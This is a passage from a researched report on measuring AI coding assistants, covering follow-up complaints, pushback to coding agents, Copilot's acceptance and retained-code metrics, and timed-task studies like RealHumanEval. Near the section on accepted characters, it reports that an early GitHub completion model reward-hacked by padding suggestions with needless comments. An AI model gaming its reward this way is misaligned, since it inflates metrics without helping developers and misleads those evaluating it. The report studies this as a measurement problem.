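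Follow-up messages to ChatGPT, by contrast, skew positive. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers found positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025. Technical help was among the categories with the lowest ratios of positive to negative follow-ups. The classification may have been unreliable, since Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human labellers in the same study barely agreed on the quality of an interaction (kappa 0.13). The ratio of good to bad follow-ups therefore depends heavily on the users, the tasks and the labelling rules.

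Many failures may draw no complaint, even though complaints dominate Cider Chat's messages. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 63% as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and the share was still 50% among conversations with more than one user message. Complaints were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it fail. No user confirmed the model's judgements, so the exact shares are uncertain.

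Some of the silent users had accepted a wrong answer because it sounded confident. A developer misled this way may even write "thanks" before testing the code, and that message would count as a success.

### Corrections to coding agents

Agents edit files and run commands as well as answering questions, so developers have more to object to. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The figure rises to 50% when it includes the times they interrupted the agent before it finished.

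About 8% of follow-up messages in Cider Chat were negative, a lower share than Baumann and colleagues found for pushback. Part of the difference must come from the tools and the people using them, but the two teams also counted different things. Baumann and colleagues counted corrections, rejections and reports of failure as pushback, whatever their tone, and gave their classifier the conversation leading up to each message. They would count a polite request to undo a change, which may well be neutral under Google's rule.

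A session can succeed despite pushback. A language model rated the success of each SWE-chat session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. Human readers gave similar ratings to a sample of 100. Many developers apparently correct an agent several times and still get most of what they asked for, so the 46% is not a failure rate.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted episodes instead of messages. They searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that had led the developer to object or correct the agent, and counted each breakdown once. A language model identified 29,896 candidates. The same model then checked them and rejected 46%, often because the developer had not objected to the behavior it had flagged. Two human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes to be genuine.

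In command-line sessions, this method found about 5 episodes for every 100 developer messages. Most of those sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for which Baumann and colleagues had reported pushback in 41% of turns. Both figures can be right because one breakdown may take several messages to sort out, and Tang and colleagues preferred missing an episode to counting one that hadn't happened. But a company that counted pushback as Baumann and colleagues did would report a rate about eight times as high as one that used Tang and colleagues' method, from much the same logs.

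Tang and colleagues could see how the problem ended in only 9.33% of episodes. They attribute this to developers reporting failures more readily than they confirm that a fix has worked, the same imbalance as in chat. Many of the problems in the other 91% of episodes were probably solved.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers often correct an agent's work by hand when the change is simple or when they expect further prompting to waste time. Some failures therefore never appear in follow-up messages. Small bugs are more likely to go unrecorded than ignored instructions, because a developer can fix a bug by hand but has to say something to an agent that keeps ignoring an instruction. In Tang and colleagues' data, 38% of episodes involved a broken instruction and 18% involved faulty code, but the true gap may be smaller because of these missing messages.

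Surveys can reach developers whose reactions are never logged. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent had the wrong idea of the task or was going the wrong way. The next most common reasons were a mistaken or needlessly complex solution (54%) and edits that went beyond the request (51%). These answers depend on memory, but they support the view that many of the problems are disagreements over what the developer wanted.

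### Complaints as training data

Nam and colleagues suggest using the tone of follow-up messages to choose conversations for researchers to read and examples for training. Training would need another check to remove misclassified messages, which researchers can discard as they read.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether complaints make good training material. They took conversations in which a user had objected to an answer and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write replacements. In one version, GPT-4o-mini was given only the original request; in the other, it was also given the old answer and the complaint. They then trained smaller models on the replacements. With conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, including the complaint raised one small model's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions.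 On the longer and harder questions of WildBench, it lowered the score from 27.97 to 23.38, below the model's score of 26.0 before any training.

Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, so training a model to repeat the responses users praise could make it less safe.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem is largely how researchers evaluate the results. They asked two models to improve answers that had drawn complaints. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed it in 26% and 53%. In cases where only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem, another language model preferred that answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54%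 for the smaller. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to score their results, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback.

The reply also has a weakness, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a problem as fixed if the new answer dealt with the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Their automatic check also agreed poorly with human judgement on the real conversations (kappa 0.24). Their more convincing evidence comes from answers into which they deliberately inserted errors. On those answers, the check agreed well with people (kappa 0.81), and feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

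Before running the tests on real conversations, the researchers removed complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Cider Chat's scores don't separate the two kinds of feedback, so a developer who changes their mind can lower an answer's score as much as one who finds a bug in it. As with the ratings of AutoCommenter's guidelines, this matters less in comparisons, such as when the editor company Cursor compares versions of a model by their rates of dissatisfied follow-ups.

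## Acceptance rate and surviving code in GitHub Copilot

Developers don't comment on most chat answers and agent edits, but they accept or reject every inline completion they are shown, and the editor logs which. Copilot also checks what happens to accepted code over the next ten minutes. In 2022, GitHub's researchers used these logs to compare several measurements and found that acceptance rate best matched developers' own opinions of the tool. Many companies then judged coding assistants by it. GitHub has since concluded that relying on it too heavily leads to worse suggestions.

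### From opportunity to surviving code

Copilot's editor plugin logs an "opportunity" when simple rules indicate that a completion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. Copilot shows no completion for most opportunities. Ziegler and colleagues followed 2,047 users for four weeks ending on 12 March 2022. The average user was active in 77 separate hours of that period. The counts below are means per user, and the percentages are calculated from those means.

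| Stage | Mean per user | Share of opportunities | Share of shown | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | 100% | – | – |
| Shown | 1,872 | 14.3% | 100% | – |
| Accepted | 504 | 3.9% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 2.9% | 20.4% | 75.9% |
| Unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 1.8% | 12.9% | 47.8% |

GitHub could truthfully report from these logs that developers accept 27% of suggestions, that 76% of accepted suggestions survive more or less intact, or that fewer than 2% of opportunities end in untouched code. The right figure depends on the question. The 73% of displayed suggestions that developers refused measures how often Copilot showed them code they did not use. A company trying to cut its computing bill would also count completions that the model generated but nobody saw. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich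 and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, which makes code editors, only 31% of generated completions reached the screen and developers accepted 31% of those, or about one in ten of all completions generated.

Copilot users made most of their edits to accepted completions within 30 seconds. The average user accepted 504 completions, of which 175 had changed by then and 88 more changed in the next nine and a half minutes. Developers probably already had many of the early edits in mind when they pressed Tab. After ten minutes, about 141 of the 504 had light edits, such as a renamed variable, and about 122 had heavy edits or were gone.

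Heavy users also have a large influence on the totals. Users accepted an average of 504 completions each, but the median was 293. Pooling everyone's suggestions gives an acceptance rate of 27%, while the average of the users' individual rates is 26% and the median is 24%. These differences are small, but they could be larger in a company where a few enthusiasts accept most of the completions.

Acceptance rate depends on what counts as accepting a suggestion. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool modelled on Copilot and gave it to 55 programming students for an hour-long exercise. On average, a student pressed Tab and left the code alone 17.1 times, pressed Tab and edited the code immediately 17.7 times, and pressed Tab and deleted it 0.6 times. The average student also ignored 36.3 suggestions and typed out another 1.3 by hand. If these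 categories cover everything the students saw, they pressed Tab for 48% of suggestions. Hutchison and colleagues count suggestions typed out by hand as accepted, but not those the student edits or deletes straight away. Under their rule, the students accepted 25%.

### The survey behind the acceptance rate

GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying the free preview of Copilot and had agreed to receive messages. Ziegler and colleagues could match 2,047 replies to usage logs, or about 12% of the people emailed. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-level scale. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score for perceived productivity, then calculated its correlation with each usage measure.

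| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, per suggestion shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, per suggestion shown | 0.23 |
| Accepted, per active hour | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, per suggestion shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters, per active hour | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes, per suggestion accepted | 0.04 |
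| Number of suggestions shown | 0.01 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, per suggestion accepted | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate has the highest correlation, but 0.24 is weak. It accounts for about 6% of the variation in developers' scores (0.24² = 0.058). If both quantities have roughly bell-shaped distributions, then for two developers picked at random, the one with the higher acceptance rate also reports the higher productivity about 58% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Adding the number of suggestions shown per hour, the best second measure, explained only about another 0.2% of the variation.

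GitHub described the result in stronger terms in public. GitHub's *Research* (2022) sorted users into four groups by how useful they found Copilot and reported a "stark difference" between the groups' acceptance rates. Both descriptions can be accurate, because averaging hundreds of people cancels out most of the variation between individuals. A company can therefore learn something from the acceptance rates of large groups but very little from one developer's.

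The order of the top few measures in the table is also less certain than it looks. With about 1,780 users, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.24 runs from about 0.20 to 0.28, and the correlations for several other measures fall inside it. A direct comparison would be more precise because all the measures come from the same users, but the top few are still close. The difference between acceptance rate and the share of accepted code that survived is much clearer.

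The survey is explicit feedback with low coverage. GitHub validated acceptance rate against answers from the 12% who replied, all of whom had volunteered for the preview. If people who disliked Copilot had mostly left or ignored the email, the remaining scores would cover a narrower range, which tends to weaken a correlation. The true correlation for all users could then be higher than 0.24. It could also be lower if the people who replied were unusually consistent in both accepting many suggestions and praising Copilot.

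A developer who likes new tools may both accept suggestions readily and rate their own productivity highly, so acceptance rate and perceived productivity could correlate even if accepting suggestions saved no time. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, which doesn't make the developer more productive. Their study measured perceived productivity, so acceptance rate also needs to be checked against timed tasks.

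The study also doesn't show whether a company can use acceptance rate to choose between models, because it compared different people using the same model. If trusting developers accept more suggestions and feel more productive whatever the model, acceptance would correlate with perceived productivity across developers, but a model that raised everyone's acceptance rate might still help nobody. Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model, which may be reasonable, but they did not test this in their survey.

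### Why surviving code did not match opinion

Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that persistence was not a better measure than acceptance. They had expected it to be, because accepting code and later deleting it wastes a developer's time.

The two ways of measuring survival in the table are linked by simple arithmetic:

unchanged ÷ shown = (accepted ÷ shown) × (unchanged ÷ accepted)

The first factor on the right, the acceptance rate, correlates with perceived productivity at 0.24, while the second, the persistence rate, does not correlate with it. Their product correlates with it at 0.17, probably mostly because of acceptance. A company could therefore report that surviving code predicts satisfaction if it divides by suggestions shown, or that it does not if it divides by suggestions accepted.

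The researchers explain the missing correlation by arguing that a suggestion can be valuable as a template, even if the developer then rewrites much of it. GitHub put this more strongly, reporting that developers "didn't care that much" about reworking a suggestion if it was a suitable starting point. But none of the 12 survey statements mentions rework. GitHub inferred this attitude from the missing correlation, which could have other explanations.

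Persistence depends on how choosy a developer is about accepting suggestions. Someone who accepts only obvious completions, such as a closing bracket, will rarely need to change them, while someone who accepts a rough draft of a whole function will edit more and may get more help. Carelessness also raises persistence, since a developer who doesn't notice a mistake leaves it in place. And an edit within ten minutes may have nothing to do with the suggestion's quality, because developers also rename things and change their minds about code they wrote themselves.

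To test for carelessness, Hutchison and colleagues had their tool sometimes make a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as decreasing a counter that should increase, without warning the students. Students who pressed Tab and kept the code for a larger share of all suggestions also tended to accept a larger share of the wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This correlation is partly automatic, because wrong suggestions accepted with Tab also counted towards a student's Tab rate. The students were also all beginners solving one exercise. Still, a high acceptance rate can come from inattention as well as from good suggestions, and code accepted inattentively may persist for longer than ten minutes.

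GitHub could test the template explanation by asking developers about particular suggestions soon after they had accepted and rewritten them. If developers called most of these suggestions useful, that would directly support the explanation. Persistence would also be more informative if it were measured later. Google's comparison of Gemini models, for instance, counted accepted code that survived until the developer submitted the change, by which time the developer had usually run the code.

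### What else changes the acceptance rate

Acceptance rates vary by programming language. Ziegler and colleagues found higher rates in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, the most common language among Copilot users at the time. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's use by more than 400 developers at a company that sells business data. Over 26 days in late 2024, acceptance rates at Zoominfo ranged from about 14% to 32% by language. They were around 30% for the four most used programming languages and lower for web page markup, style sheets, data files and database queries.

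A change in the mix of work can look like a change in the assistant. Suppose a team accepts 30% of suggestions in TypeScript and 15% in SQL, a database language. If SQL grows from 10% of the team's suggestions to 40%, the overall rate drops from 28.5% to 24%, even though the rate for each language hasn't changed. Reporting each language separately avoids this problem. It also guards against a risk Ziegler and colleagues raise, that a company will improve the overall rate by serving popular languages better and rare ones worse.

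Acceptance rates also vary over the week. Among Copilot users in the United States, they averaged 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. A regression that included each user's habits separated the effect of the day from the effect of who was coding. Users who coded almost entirely on weekdays had acceptance rates about 3.5 percentage points lower than those with the smallest share of weekday coding, but whether a suggestion appeared on a weekday made a difference of only 0.4 points. Users also accepted up to 2 points more at their usual coding times, so a weekday programmer working on a Sunday tended to accept less than normal.

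The weekend figure is therefore higher mainly because different people are coding. Bakal and colleagues also saw acceptance rise on most weekends at Zoominfo, but could not explain it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* found no important difference between workdays and other days, but it ignored effects below a minimum size, and a two-point gap would have been far below that minimum.

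That study shows how much acceptance depends on the person and the setting. The data came from 113 developers on 12 projects at one company. Acceptance tended to be higher among developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous seven days, and in projects where acceptance had already been higher. The researchers then trained a small model to predict each decision before the suggestion appeared. Its 12 inputs covered the developer's recent habits, the project's recent history and the version of the editor, but not the suggested code.

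The model predicted 97.3% of decisions correctly. A program that always predicted a refusal would have been right about 90% of the time, because developers in the test data accepted only about one suggestion in ten. The model identified 86% of the acceptances, and 86% of the acceptances it predicted were correct. Without the developer's past acceptance rate, its accuracy fell to 90.8%, and without the editor version it fell to 89.9%.

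A developer's past acceptance rate reflects more than temperament, since the assistant may be better at some developers' kind of code. The editor version may also partly reflect the assistant's quality. The researchers used it as a stand-in for the version of the underlying model, which the company kept confidential. Acceptance was lower in newer editors, which the company attributed to the model's training data having become outdated. With only 113 developers, the editor version may also partly identify individuals. These results still make it risky to compare two teams by acceptance rate, because their rates could differ for years without either team having a better assistant.

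### Showing fewer suggestions

A company can also raise acceptance without improving the model, by hiding suggestions that developers are likely to refuse. De Moor and colleagues added such a filter at JetBrains and compared users with and without it. Acceptance rose by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the language, while the share of all code that came from completion fell by 10% to 14%. The falls were not statistically significant, as each group had only 62 to 151 users, but they agreed with the team's tests on past data. Users therefore probably got slightly less code from completion, though the suggestions they saw were better on average.

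A similar calculation is possible for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. In November 2025, GitHub reported how each new model changed the rate of suggestions shown and the acceptance rate compared with the model it replaced. Multiplying the two gives the change in the number of suggestions accepted, assuming that both figures are relative changes and that the number of opportunities to show a suggestion stayed the same.

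| Release in 2025 | Rate of suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

The April model had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but the only rise in the number of accepted suggestions. The later models had other advantages. Developers had complained that the feature interrupted them too often, and the May model interrupted them a fifth less often while giving them about as many edits they wanted. The rate at which people hid suggestions also fell with every release. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates would rank April last and would not know that developers accepted slightly fewer edits after the November release.

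### Suggestions, lines and characters

Acceptance rate counts a single closing bracket the same as a 20-line function. At Zoominfo, developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. The daily averages work out to about 2.3 lines per suggestion but only about 1.4 per acceptance. Developers either preferred short suggestions or took only the beginning of long ones. The acceptance rate cannot distinguish these cases, because a partial acceptance counts in full. GitHub's *Glossary* (2024), a guide for customers measuring Copilot's effects, also counts partial acceptances this way.

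Counting acceptance by lines instead of suggestions can also change a comparison between tools. Zoominfo's developers accepted similar shares of suggestions in their two main editors, but the share of lines accepted was about 50% higher in one of them, Microsoft's VS Code. Copilot's suggestions were shorter on average in VS Code, which may partly explain the difference.

Counting accepted characters removes the reward for splitting suggestions. Suppose again that splitting every suggestion in half turns 30 acceptances out of 100 into 60 out of 130, for the same code. If each original suggestion has 50 characters, developers accept 1,500 characters either way. The denominator still matters, because accepted characters per hour stay about the same, but accepted characters per suggestion shown fall from 15 to 11.5, which would make the split look harmful.

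In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explained that the company had originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It had since realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which developers said did not meet their needs. Suppose one model offers 10 characters at a time and developers accept half of its suggestions, while another offers 60 characters and they accept a quarter. The first model has twice the acceptance rate, but for every 100 suggestions shown, it contributes 500 characters and the second contributes 1,500. Which one helps more also depends on how long developers spend reading the 75 longer suggestions they refuse.

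GitHub therefore began to optimise also for the characters that developers accept and then keep ("accepted and retained characters"). Its new model raised that measure by 20% and acceptance rate by 12%. If both figures are relative changes per suggestion shown, retained characters per accepted suggestion rose by about 7% (1.20 ÷ 1.12 = 1.07). In that case, most of the improvement came from developers accepting more suggestions, and a smaller part from suggestions that were longer or better retained. GitHub does not state how long characters must remain to count as retained, so the 20% is hard to compare with the ten-minute figures from 2022.

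GitHub's own survey gives this change little support. In 2022, perceived productivity correlated at 0.16 with accepted characters per hour and at 0.17 with accepted characters per suggestion shown, both below its correlation with acceptance rate. The share of accepted code that stayed unchanged did not correlate with perceived productivity. But the survey didn't include retained characters as they are now defined, and it compared people rather than models. It also covered a tool that GitHub had built, or was still building, to maximise acceptance. The argument for the new measure rests mainly on what developers told GitHub afterwards and on the obvious weakness of giving every suggestion equal weight.

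A measure based on length can count padding as useful code. While training the new model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, GitHub found that an early version produced completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments. Comments are notes for human readers that don't affect how a program runs, so they add characters with little risk of breaking anything. GitHub called this behavior reward hacking and penalized unnecessary comments. The company does not say that retained characters were part of the training reward, so the episode does not prove that this measure failed. But a developer who accepts a useful line with two pointless comments above it may leave them there, and all those characters would count as retained.

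GitHub now uses several checks before releasing a completion model. It runs the suggested code against tests, has another language model score the suggestions, and asks its own developers to compare models in their daily work. It then tries the model on some users and tracks acceptance, retained characters, speed and other measures. A model that gains on one measure by padding or splitting its suggestions is likely to do worse on another. Someone still has to judge how much of one measure to give up for another.

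### What Copilot's customers can see

Companies that buy Copilot get a different set of figures. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release, in February, of a dashboard and data service that let managers follow usage. GitHub still tells customers that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions means they are "relevant and useful", and recommends using the trend in acceptance to judge whether developers trust the output. GitHub's list of available measures includes lines suggested and lines added, but not how much accepted code survives, which is the measure GitHub adopted to correct the faults of acceptance rate.

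Managers can see figures for individual developers, which gives developers a reason to change how they behave. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article for engineering managers, Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warned that developers under pressure might accept suggestions just to look efficient. A developer could bring their acceptance rate close to 100% by pressing Tab on every suggestion and deleting what was not needed. GitHub's 2024 guide advised customers to look for improvement over time instead of setting fixed targets, but a manager who expects the rate to keep rising creates much the same pressure.

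Laura Tacho of DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, told LeadDev that acceptance rate had been useful early on, when companies needed to know whether the tools worked at all. She now strongly advises against treating it as a key measure of productivity, and the framework she helped write instead uses measures such as weekly use, time saved and cost.

GitHub has also added measures that are closer to finished work. One, the "adoption multiplier", divides the average number of pull requests merged by engaged Copilot users by the average for passive users. GitHub presents it as the potential gain from using Copilot more. But developers count as engaged only if they have qualifying activity on at least two days in the past 28. Someone who spends most of the month in meetings or on leave is less likely to reach that threshold and will also merge fewer pull requests, so the multiplier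 could be well above 1 even if Copilot had no effect on anyone's output.

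## Acceptance compared with measured performance in RealHumanEval

GitHub's researchers found a correlation of 0.24 between acceptance rate and developers' opinions of their own productivity, but they did not time anyone's work. For *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website that times people as they solve programming tasks, with or without a language model, and logs which suggestions they accept.

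### Timed tasks with seven models

The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists and social media, and kept 243 after removing 20 who completed no task or stopped writing code for 15 minutes. About 80% were computer science students, though roughly two-thirds of all participants had at least two years of professional programming experience.

A control group of 39 people worked without a model. Three groups had inline completion from CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b or GPT-3.5. Three other groups could chat with versions of the same models, and a fourth chat group had GPT-4o. Each of these seven groups had about 25 to 35 people. Participants were assigned to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which the researchers added later, when that model came out.

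Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many Python tasks as they could, without searching the web or pasting in text from elsewhere. The 17 tasks included interview-style puzzles, changes to existing code and data manipulation. In one data task, participants saw a table before and after a transformation and had to work out the rules behind it. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. The models did not receive the task descriptions, because an assistant normally has to infer what the developer wants from the code or messages.

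The site displayed a completion whenever a participant stopped typing for two seconds or pressed a shortcut. Participants accepted about 11% of the 5,204 completions shown. They also sent 1,055 chat messages and copied code from 36% of the replies. The acceptance rate for completions is much lower than Copilot's 27%. This is unsurprising because Copilot shows suggestions selectively, whereas the site offered one at every pause and cut it off at a random length, often in the middle of a function.

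### Acceptance and time saved

People in the control group took about 400 seconds per task. The table compares the three models that provided both completion and chat.

| Measure | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task (completion and chat combined) | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Completions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies from which participants copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
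| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Frustration with completion, out of 20 (control group: 9.6) | 11.9 | 13.5 | 8.1 |

A company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would pick the smaller one, even though people using the larger one finished tasks more than a minute sooner. Acceptance rate correctly ranked GPT-3.5 first, as did every other measure. It therefore ranked two of the three pairs of models correctly, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often it ranks models wrongly.

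The evidence for the incorrect pair is also weak. If CodeLlama-34b had no effect on time, a difference at least as large as the measured saving would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). The p-value for the gap between 5% and 9% acceptance is 0.19, and neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The time figures also combine completion and chat, while acceptance applies only to completion. Mozannar and colleagues combined the two when they recruited about 30 people per group instead of the planned 50, though they report the same trend in each separately.

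The chat groups provide firmer evidence. Participants using CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than those using CodeLlama-7b, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. They copied code from 27% of replies, compared with 29% for the CodeLlama-7b group, so the copying rate did not reflect the measured difference in speed.

Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Of those who commented on its completions, 54% complained that the model lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions had nothing to do with the preceding code or were in the wrong programming language. In chat, its replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the other two models.

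A model can irritate people and still save them time if its bad suggestions are quick to dismiss and its good ones are very good. Suppose a developer accepts five of a model's 100 suggestions, each saving a minute, and spends a second dismissing each of the rest. The net saving is 205 seconds. If the developer accepts nine of another model's 100 suggestions, but each saves 15 seconds, the net saving is 44 seconds. Mozannar and colleagues did not measure the time saved by individual suggestions, so this is only one possible explanation.

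Participants' ratings of the chat models also did not fully match measured performance. They rated GPT-4o the most helpful, at 6.9 out of 10, but it saved 60 seconds per task, slightly less than GPT-3.5 did. That difference was not statistically significant. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed, which the researchers attribute to the short session.

### What an acceptance or a dismissal can mean

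Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had already studied what programmers do around each suggestion, in a paper that shares the title *Reading Between the Lines* with Nam and colleagues' study of chat. They gave 21 programmers at a large company up to 20 minutes to do a task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing between each logged event and the next. They accepted 34% of suggestions overall, but the rate varied widely with what they were doing while the suggestion was on the screen.

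| Activity while the suggestion was on the screen | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| Putting off checking it until later | 98% |
| Checking it | 80% |
| Thinking about other code to write | 12% |
| Writing a comment or some code to prompt a better suggestion | 11% |
| Writing new code | 7% |

In the study, people writing new code often kept going without checking Copilot's suggestions, so their rejections are weak evidence of the suggestions' quality. The same is true of people writing prompts, who accepted few suggestions along the way but ended 81% of their 59 prompting attempts by accepting one.

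Programmers sometimes pressed Tab to accept a suggestion before deciding whether the code was good. Copilot showed suggestions in plain grey, and accepted code was easier to read because it appeared in the editor's usual colours. Copilot also sometimes offered code one line at a time, and programmers accepted several lines to see where they led. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The two groups were of similar length, so length does not explain the difference.

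When programmers accept a suggestion before checking it, the time between display and acceptance also understates how long they spend checking. For these suggestions, that time averaged 3.3 seconds, but the average rose to 15.2 seconds when later checking was included. Checking suggestions took up 22% of programmers' time across the session, more than any other activity. These figures come from a small group, about half of whom had never used Copilot before, and experienced users may check faster.

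Acceptance in RealHumanEval also depended on whether participants had asked for a completion. They were three to ten times as likely to accept one they had requested as one that appeared automatically. Someone who presses the shortcut wants a suggestion at that moment and is probably ready to read it. CodeLlama-34b's overall acceptance rate was lower than CodeLlama-7b's, but it appeared to be higher among requested completions.

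A change in the mix of requested and automatic suggestions can therefore change the overall acceptance rate even if the model stays the same, just as a change in the mix of programming languages can. A company can avoid this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of suggestion.

### Why persistence agreed with task time

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recommended measuring how many accepted suggestions survive for a set period, such as ten minutes, because people often accept code before checking it. The later RealHumanEval study used shorter periods, checking whether each accepted completion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. This matches how the models ranked on task time better than acceptance does.

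At GitHub, by contrast, the share of accepted code that survived barely correlated with perceived productivity. The two results are compatible because GitHub asked whether people whose code survived felt more productive, while Mozannar and colleagues asked whether models whose code survived helped people finish sooner. A developer who rewrites a rough template may still be satisfied with it, but the rewriting adds time to a short task with a fixed goal.

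GitHub's study also compared people using one model, whereas RealHumanEval compared groups using different models. In GitHub's study, differences in how readily people accepted suggestions could obscure differences in the quality of the code. Random assignment in RealHumanEval spread choosy people roughly evenly among the groups. The two studies agree that acceptance is related to developers' opinions, since acceptance in RealHumanEval was also higher where participants found the model more helpful.

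The case for persistence is still weak. With three models, the slowest would also rank last for persistence a third of the time by chance. Few completions were accepted, too. If CodeLlama-34b supplied about a third of the 5,204 completions, its 5% acceptance rate amounts to fewer than 100 accepted. People who accept only one suggestion in 20 may also pick unusually good ones, which would raise persistence regardless of the model's general quality. That cannot fully explain the results, though, because GPT-3.5 had both the highest acceptance rate and high persistence.

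### Useful code that fails its tests

Programmers can value code that does not work. For *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2023), Dibia, Fourney and colleagues asked 49 professional programmers to rate code from five models, shown beside a correct solution. Of the samples that failed their tests, 42% still scored at least "somewhat useful". One failing function, meant to count even and odd digits, needed only one added call to remove the minus sign from negative numbers.

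Ratings of value correlated at 0.94 with how little effort the programmer thought a correction would need, and at 0.87 with perceived accuracy. Each person gave these ratings one after another, which probably made them more alike. The 42% is also probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many problems on which a model's code failed the tests but closely resembled the correct solution. Participants judged how useful each sample would be as a starting point, without having to finish the task themselves.

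This is a good argument against judging each suggestion by whether it passes a test, but a weaker one against RealHumanEval, which tests the participant's finished program. If a faulty suggestion is easy to repair and saves effort, the participant should finish sooner, which the task time will reflect. Task time doesn't capture other reasons for liking a suggestion, such as finding the work less tiring or learning a new technique.

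### Accepting suggestions and passing tests in Clover

RealHumanEval compared models, but managers may also want to know whether developers who accept more suggestions do better work. Hutchison and colleagues studied this in their experiment with programming students using a completion tool called Clover. Students with a high tab-accept rate tended to accept more of the deliberately wrong suggestions, but the rate barely correlated with the number of tests their finished program passed (−0.10).

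Accepting wrong suggestions was also only weakly related to test results, at −0.17. Some students may have accepted bad code quickly and corrected it after running the program. The number of times a student ran the code was most strongly related to success, at 0.26. Students who ran their code more often tended to spend less time looking at each suggestion before acting.

The study could have missed a moderate relationship, because with 55 students the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.10 runs from about −0.36 to 0.17. The test results also did not distinguish well between students, since 22 passed all 26 tests and many others had programs that did not run. Still, the results suggest that a high acceptance rate indicates inattention more reliably than it indicates success.

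### METR's trial on real projects

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that a 35-minute exercise leaves out much of what developers do. Real tasks can take hours or months, and people must fit their changes into code that others will maintain. Commercial assistants also have features that the RealHumanEval site lacked.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on real work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's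 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined each task before the toss, an assistant could not improve the result simply by producing more code.

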